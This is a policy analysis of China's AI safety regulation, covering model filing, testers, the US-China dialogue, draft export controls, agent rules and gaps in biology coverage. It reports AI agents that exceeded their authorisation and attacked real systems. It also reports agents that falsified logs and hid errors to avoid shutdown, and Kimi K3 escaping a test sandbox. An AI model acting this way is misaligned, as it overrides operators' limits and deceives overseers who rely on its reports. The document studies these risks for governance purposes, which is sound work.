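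The motive is much weaker for biology. Pathogens are hard to aim, an outbreak could spread back to the country that started it, and China has joined the treaty banning biological weapons. Security agencies' incentives therefore make them more plausible testers of biological misuse than of hacking, though they would be the least open about their findings.

### The case for the CAC

The divided system has strengths. A regulator does not have to run every test itself. Aviation authorities rely heavily on tests by aircraft makers, but they need the power to refuse approval and enough skilled staff to spot a bad test. The CAC can already refuse approval, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give inspectors technical help.

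Chinese developers are also used to this kind of supervision. The developers Asia Society's researchers met in Shanghai found existing rules burdensome but followed them. They would probably run a biology test too if they needed the result to launch a service, whereas the least careful developer could decline a voluntary test.

Li Yangchun's scheme of self-assessment, third-party checks and official spot checks would suit this division of labour. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* says China relies on outside testing and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and private testers could do the verification, and specialists could handle biology. Triolo thinks foreigners who kept asking for a single Chinese safety institute may have asked the wrong question, because China often governs important technologies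 through several overlapping bodies.

The workload looks manageable if regulators select only frontier models for full review. If 30 models a year each took ten people four weeks, the reviews would require 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. These numbers are invented, and difficult models would take longer, but even three times as many staff would be a small expense for the Chinese government. Finding enough biologists and agent specialists willing to do the work would be harder than paying them.

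This case is convincing for hacking because the testers and the regulator already exist and the security ministries have good reason to help. It is less convincing for loss of control during development, since the CAC's authority begins only when a service is offered to the public. For biology, it depends on a partnership with pathogen experts that nobody has publicly announced.

Li's scheme also doesn't specify who chooses the third party. If companies could hire any approved tester, testers with lenient methods would get more business. The CAC could prevent this by assigning testers itself and paying them from fees charged to every filing company. It would also have to repeat some tests in secret, or its spot checks might amount to rereading the company's report.

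### Secret results

A system with good testers could still fail without anyone outside noticing, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. Suppose companies submit 40 frontier models in a year and four of them are dangerous. The CAC would approve 36 with a perfect test and 38 with a test that missed half of the dangerous ones. Since the public doesn't know how many models were submitted, it couldn't tell from either list whether the test had worked.

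There are good reasons to keep some results private, beyond the risk of helping an attacker. Companies may share more with a regulator that won't embarrass them. The American tests of hacking ability will also be classified, to avoid revealing what the government knows about cyber operations.

But secrecy removes one of the few checks on officials with mixed motives. If the CAC approved a model under pressure from an industrial ministry, or the military took an interest in one that failed, outsiders would see only whether the model's name was listed. CAICT anonymises most of its results, which has a similar effect. Readers learn that some models failed badly, but customers can't avoid those models and other researchers can't repeat the tests on them. Developers also publish few results, as SemiAnalysis documented, which makes independent comparisons even harder to find.

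The CAC could publish enough to let people judge the tests without helping attackers. Each year it could report how many models it reviewed, how many failed at first, what kinds of test it used and how many services it restricted. It could also run its tests on models that others have already measured. For example, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network. If the Chinese test found no hacking ability in K3, outsiders would know that the test was weak.

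Publishing test results would also help address a complaint that Chinese officials already have. Wang Lihong accused some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit foreign AI, and credible Chinese results on the same models would be a better response than publishing nothing.

Independent testers are beginning to assess the models they can access. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes a public assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company. Fangcun found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of its operating restrictions. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that open weights make such testing easier, while outsiders have limited access to closed systems. The company has a commercial interest in demand for safety testing,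 and a state newspaper chose to publicise the results. Even so, the report shows that a Chinese tester can publish an unwelcome finding about a leading Chinese developer. Such testing does not cover closed models, or open models before their weights are released, when a launch check would matter most.

### The dialogue with the United States

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to the news site Arab48, the White House document did not specify the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents it would cover.

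Asia Society concluded, before that agreement, that approval from the two leaders creates a channel, but that getting anything done through it requires agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds. The two governments had already held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and generalists led both delegations, the talks produced no lasting process, and the channel did not survive the change of American president. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that the Americans wanted to discuss misuse while the Chinese side criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry.

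CAISI is a government agency that tests models, but its natural counterpart in China, CnAISDA, is a network that doesn't. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but can't direct the CAC, MIIT or the military. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members with real authority. This is plausible, because a government that must send someone to discuss test methods has to decide who is responsible for them.

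US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of such an exchange on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It remains uncertain whether the two sides have exchanged any test methods.

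Some methods would be much easier to share than others. Both countries need ways to detect when a model has recognised a test, and these give neither side a weapon. The difficult biology questions are dangerous in themselves, so the two sides could more safely compare how they choose experts, grade answers and decide that a score is alarming. The American hacking benchmark is classified. Access to the models themselves seems out of reach for now. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests could be used to collect intelligence, and that inspecting a model's weights and code would probably cross a red line.

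Asia Society expects the talks to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. According to its conference report, proposals about stopping malicious people likewise appealed to Chinese participants more than scenarios about runaway AI. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that human control is no longer an awkward subject for diplomats, though general statements about it are easier to agree on than tests.

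The incident channel would also depend on domestic reporting rules. Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff. If a Chinese developer did not have to tell the CAC that an agent had escaped from a test, Beijing might have nothing to send.

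A shared test method would reach the filing system only if TC260 wrote it into a standard and the CAC enforced it. Zhou Bowen is well placed to help get it into a standard, since he runs China's strongest public testing laboratory, leads TC260's AI safety group and has called for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. To enforce it, the CAC would have to be willing to delay a Chinese company's launch over the results of a test designed partly with foreigners.

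## Do China's other AI rules already cover these risks?

China's other AI rules cover some of these risks, mostly hacking and AI agents that overstep their instructions. The most detailed are draft export controls, which set numerical thresholds for frontier models and name specific attack abilities, but they would apply only when technology leaves the country. The rules on agents apply inside China but so far impose only general duties. None of these rules requires anyone to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

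### Announcement No. 48

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). The commerce ministry has revised this catalogue since 2001, and the government has used it in trade disputes. In 2020, according to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold.

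Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). It warns companies not to confuse the draft list with the other half of the announcement, which is already in force.

That other half is an interim registration system. Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the commerce ministry before it exports any technology on the draft list, even if the export was already under way. Registration applies in four situations:

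- the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology
- the ministry specifies some other case

The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. It also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for interim registration in any earlier revision and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it finalizes the list.

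Registration records an export but, unlike a licence, does not authorise it. A registration requirement can come to work like a licence in practice, as filing did, but this has not yet happened with exports.

The third situation closely resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed in 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale on investment grounds in April 2026. ChinaTalk notes that under the new rules, the authorities could have required an export licence instead, and that moving the headquarters abroad would not have exempted Manus.

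The commerce ministry gave a safety reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI attack tools against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control, according to answers printed in full by the technology news site IT之家. That reason fits the entries on hacking but explains much less of the rest, which includes chip design, detectors of AI-generated video and translation software for China's minority languages. ChinaTalk classes the entry on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property.

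### Thresholds for models and agents

The draft would require a licence to export a frontier model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture. A model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions.

The first condition is that training uses at least 10^26 computing operations. The Biden administration used the same figure in 2023, and California's Senate Bill 53 also uses it. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

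The second is at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models have reached: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. To save computing power, Chinese companies tend to build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one task. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, only about 95 billion (4%) are active at a time. Counting operations therefore makes such models look weaker than they are. Counting parameters avoids this problem, but a company can easily stay below the threshold by designing its next model with 1.9 trillion.

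The third criterion is a place in the global top ten. The ministries would accept rankings by overall performance, specialised ability, number of uses, safety or training efficiency, and do not name a ranking organisation. A cheap model could need a licence because many people use it and, strangely, a model could also need one for ranking among the ten safest.

For agents, the thresholds measure skill at complex work. According to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, an agent technology needs a licence if it meets any of these descriptions:

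| Ability | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the steps |
| Cooperation | At least 60 agents work at once, agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as one agent |
| Use of tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

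The planning threshold is lower than it looks, because an agent that completes each of 20 independent steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task only about 12% of the time. More importantly for loss of control, all of these figures measure competence, so an agent could meet them and still ignore its instructions whenever they got in the way.

### Attack, escape and self-replication

The strictest AI entry on hacking would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and hiding it from security software, if the technology passes set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville lists escaping from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and self-replication among the abilities it covers. A second entry would require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, a tool that defenders need as much as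 attackers do.

Sandbox escape and self-replication are also two of the main things evaluators look for when they test for loss of control, so this entry is more relevant to that risk than anything in the filing standard. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes the entry as concerning malicious code. Self-replication may therefore mean a program spreading from computer to computer, as worms do, rather than a model copying its own weights. It is also unclear whether the entry would cover a general-purpose model if hacking were just one of its many abilities.

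The entry would probably cover a specialised attack tool. For a general model, the developer would first have to judge how well it can attack and escape, and under the interim rules the developer does this alone.

### The easier path for open releases

Whether the draft controls a restricted model depends on how the company shares it. The ministry's answers and Akin's summary give the following picture.

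| How the company shares the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
| The company runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign customer runs it on the customer's own servers | Licence |
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | No control |
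| The company uses it only inside China | No control |

This order makes sense for protecting commercial secrets while promoting Chinese open models, but it is nearly the reverse of what preventing catastrophic misuse would require. A developer that installs a model for a foreign bank would face the full licensing procedure, even though it knows its customer and can write conditions into the contract. A developer that gives the weights to everyone, including people it would never accept as customers, would get an automatic licence.

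The ministry described automatic licensing as "即报即出", roughly "report and export at once". Colville points out that no such procedure exists yet for technology. For imported goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. That would probably be long enough for a quick test of hacking ability, since British and American institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. But nobody has proposed including such a test in the licence, and Colville expects the ministry to monitor open releases instead of obstructing them. He adds that the procedure still gives officials leverage, because they could later use it to delay or block a release.

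Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish something on the banned list. However, technology already in the public domain is exempt from all the AI entries, including the bans. If a company published a model with strong attack abilities before the final rules, or by mistake afterwards, the draft would no longer cover it. The exemption is realistic, since nobody can recall published weights, but it means the rule can work only if models are checked before publication.

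南风窗 applies the exemption to current models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify because it ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public. The same goes for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which outsiders can't download, is the one large model that remains fully subject to the rule.

### After the comment period

The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the range of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the South Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, says that the final scope will follow the comments. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted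 by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer two days later, still calls the changes proposed. Both articles seem to have been written during the comment period, so their dates are only weak evidence that nothing had changed. Interim registration lasts until the final list takes effect.

### How developers responded

By mid-November, several Chinese developers had become more cautious about hacking risks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber capabilities before releasing the model early that month, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without publishing the full model's weights, a change for one of the world's most downloaded families of open models.

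The export draft may have prompted the changes, but there are several other explanations. The timing fits, and a company that expects a ban on exporting attack tools has an obvious reason not to build one into a model it sells worldwide. Ding and Anderson present the changes as following the proposal, but they quote no company that gives the draft as its reason.

Some of the caution predated the announcement. In August, two months earlier, Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. American companies had been restricting their best hacking models for months. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and other developers would want to avoid similar reports about their own models. Moonshot had its own reason to be careful, because Kimi K3 had broken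 out of a British test environment.

Whether the draft could have prompted the changes also depends on how the companies made them. Within a few weeks, a developer can train a nearly finished model to refuse hacking requests. If Tencent instead removed hacking material from the training data, it probably decided to do so before October. The draft could still have been a cause, because the commerce ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, and they may have known what to expect.

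Alibaba's decision is the hardest to attribute to the draft, because an automatic licence would have let the company publish the weights. But keeping the model closed avoids the uncertainty, since API access needs no licence. It also lets Alibaba charge for a model that its competitors would otherwise run for free.

The draft may have pushed other companies to publish sooner. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster, four days after the announcement. Colville thinks DeepInfer would arguably need a licence under the draft.

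The draft probably contributed to the caution, at least for Tencent and Moonshot, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause. If it was, an export rule has had an effect inside China, because a developer that removes an ability from a model before release also removes it for Chinese users, unless it builds them a separate version. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that leaving attack material out of training struck a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though no method could eliminate the risk. Nobody appears to have independently measured how much hacking ability Hy4 or K3.1 Pro lost.

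### Rules for AI agents

China's main rule on loss of control is a policy on AI agents issued in May 2026 by the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent decides on its own, and should keep the final say.

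"Operational" loss of control is broader than the catastrophic kind and includes milder failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or spending too much of its owner's money. The same measures would help in both cases, because a developer that can't stop a clumsy agent won't be able to stop a more capable one. But a duty to improve sets no minimum standard, so a company could satisfy it with almost any progress.

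Chinese testers have already seen this danger in tests. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, reports that CAICT tried to reproduce cases of models overstepping their limits. Under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. CAICT also found that a model might expand its own operations after meeting an obstacle. The article cautions that these findings do not show AI to be generally out of control, partly because some tests switched off the protections in public products. It calls for officials to act before the risk spreads.

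China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. It would be much stronger than GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard used in filing, because China's Standardization Law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard. The new standard could therefore cover agents that never go through filing, such as tools for businesses, but its scope is not yet public.

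TC260's earlier work gives some idea of what a standard might contain. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. The proposals include standards for testing agents, for groups of agents that work together and for classifying agents' uses by risk. The report deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limiting how far agents can act alone and giving people ways to step in.

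Recent Chinese research suggests that the tests would have to be demanding. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that perceived that they were about to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. More capable reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour.

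A team at Tianjin University had more encouraging results with AIR, a system that detects an agent's failures, contains the damage and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the duties in the May policy look achievable for ordinary failures. However, AIR guides the agent to contain the damage with the agent's own tools, which assumes the agent cooperates. If a standard tested only this kind of recovery, passing it would be little evidence that a developer could handle an agent that falsifies its logs.

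### The November plan and a general AI law

In early November, the NDRC announced plans that could go further than the agent rules. Ding and Anderson report that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, and planned to build security measures into the development process. The Vietnamese site Báo Mới described the same plans as legislation covering a model's whole life cycle, with duties to disclose risks and incidents. It is unclear from these accounts whether developers will face a binding law, technical standards or both.

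Both mention development, which is important because a rule on development could apply to a model that has no users yet. Filing applies when a model is offered as a public service, and export control applies when it is transferred abroad. The NDRC has not said publicly which models would qualify, what developers would have to test or who would check.

Binding ethics-review measures, which MIIT and nine other institutions finalised in April 2026, already require an institution's own committee to review AI projects before they start. An earlier draft called for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A committee could refuse a project to train a model on dangerous virology, or ask how the researchers would contain an autonomous agent. But its members would usually work for the institution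 proposing the project, and they would not yet have a model to test.

A general AI law could tie these pieces together, but it does not look close. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published drafts. The latest, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban certain uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classify others as high-risk, including AI in health care, courts and critical infrastructure. Its categories depend mostly on what people use a system for, so they would fit a medical chatbot better than a general model that could explain how to make a pathogen.

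That same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. State media often signal official thinking, though other scholars published arguments for a law that spring. The NDRC's November announcement makes narrower legislation on models more likely, but it does not commit China to a general law.

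### How these rules compare with filing

| Rule | Trigger | What it measures | Who decides | Binding inside China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | A public service that could influence opinion | Content and refusals | CAC | Yes |
| Interim export registration | Export of a listed technology | Nothing, it records the export | The exporter judges whether to register | Yes, but only for exports |
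| Draft export list | Export of technology above a threshold | Size, computing power, rankings, agent skills and attack ability | Commerce ministry, with the science ministry | Not yet, and only for exports |
| Agent policy | Development of AI agents | No known test | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | General duties, with unclear enforcement |
| Mandatory agent standard | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public | Yes, once in force |
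| Ethics review | Start of a research project | Ethical risks of the plan | The institution's committee, sometimes with outside experts | Yes |
| NDRC plan | Probably development as well as deployment | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet |
| General AI law | Uses of AI, in the scholars' latest draft | Level of risk | The legislature | No |

Filing is still the only one of these rules under which officials examine a working model before its public release. The draft export list is the only one with numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, but they would apply only to exports. The draft would not stop a company from offering the same attack tool to customers in Shanghai, though China's hacking laws would still apply to anyone who used it.

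### Biological misuse

Biology has the weakest coverage. Akin's summary of the 23 AI entries in the export draft includes none on biological knowledge. A frontier model that was unusually good at virology might need a licence because of its size, but a small model with the same knowledge would not.

The omission is striking because the same announcement covers dangerous biology. Its biomedicine list would ban the export of techniques for changing a pathogen's genes to give it new abilities, and for growing a pathogen through many generations so that it adapts in a chosen direction. The commerce ministry said the ban would protect human health and national biosecurity. Chinese officials have therefore decided that some laboratory knowledge is too dangerous to send abroad, but they have not applied this reasoning to a model that might explain the techniques to any user who asked.

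Regulators could try to interpret the pathogen ban as covering such a model, but that would be difficult because a model's knowledge is spread across billions of parameters and comes largely from published papers. Listing such models directly, with a threshold based on a biology test, would be clearer. Even then, the rule would only stop the technology from leaving China. It would not protect people inside the country, and a virus released there could easily spread abroad.

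China also regulates laboratories and dangerous pathogens, which would make it harder for someone with a model's instructions to obtain materials. These rules are probably a more important obstacle to an attacker than any single test of a chatbot, but regulators can't use them to find out which models make an attack easier. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models would soon be capable enough in both biology and hacking for people to do harm with them.

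### Internal use

China's other rules cover models that a company keeps for its own staff better than they cover biology, but the coverage is still limited. Ethics review applies before the project starts. The agent policy places duties on developers, and officials could interpret these as covering agents that work on the developer's own code, though it is unclear whether they do.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has an unreleased model and an office in Singapore. Under the export rules, it may have to register if it sends the weights to the Singapore office, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal expect the rules to affect technology that companies share within their own group. The rules don't apply if its engineers in Hangzhou let the model run for days on the company's servers with access to all its systems, even though this carries a greater risk of losing control.

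The NDRC's plan is the most likely place for a rule on internal use, but whether that rule covered anyone would depend on its threshold. The export draft's threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no Chinese model released by late October 2026, while the two-trillion-parameter threshold would have covered four.
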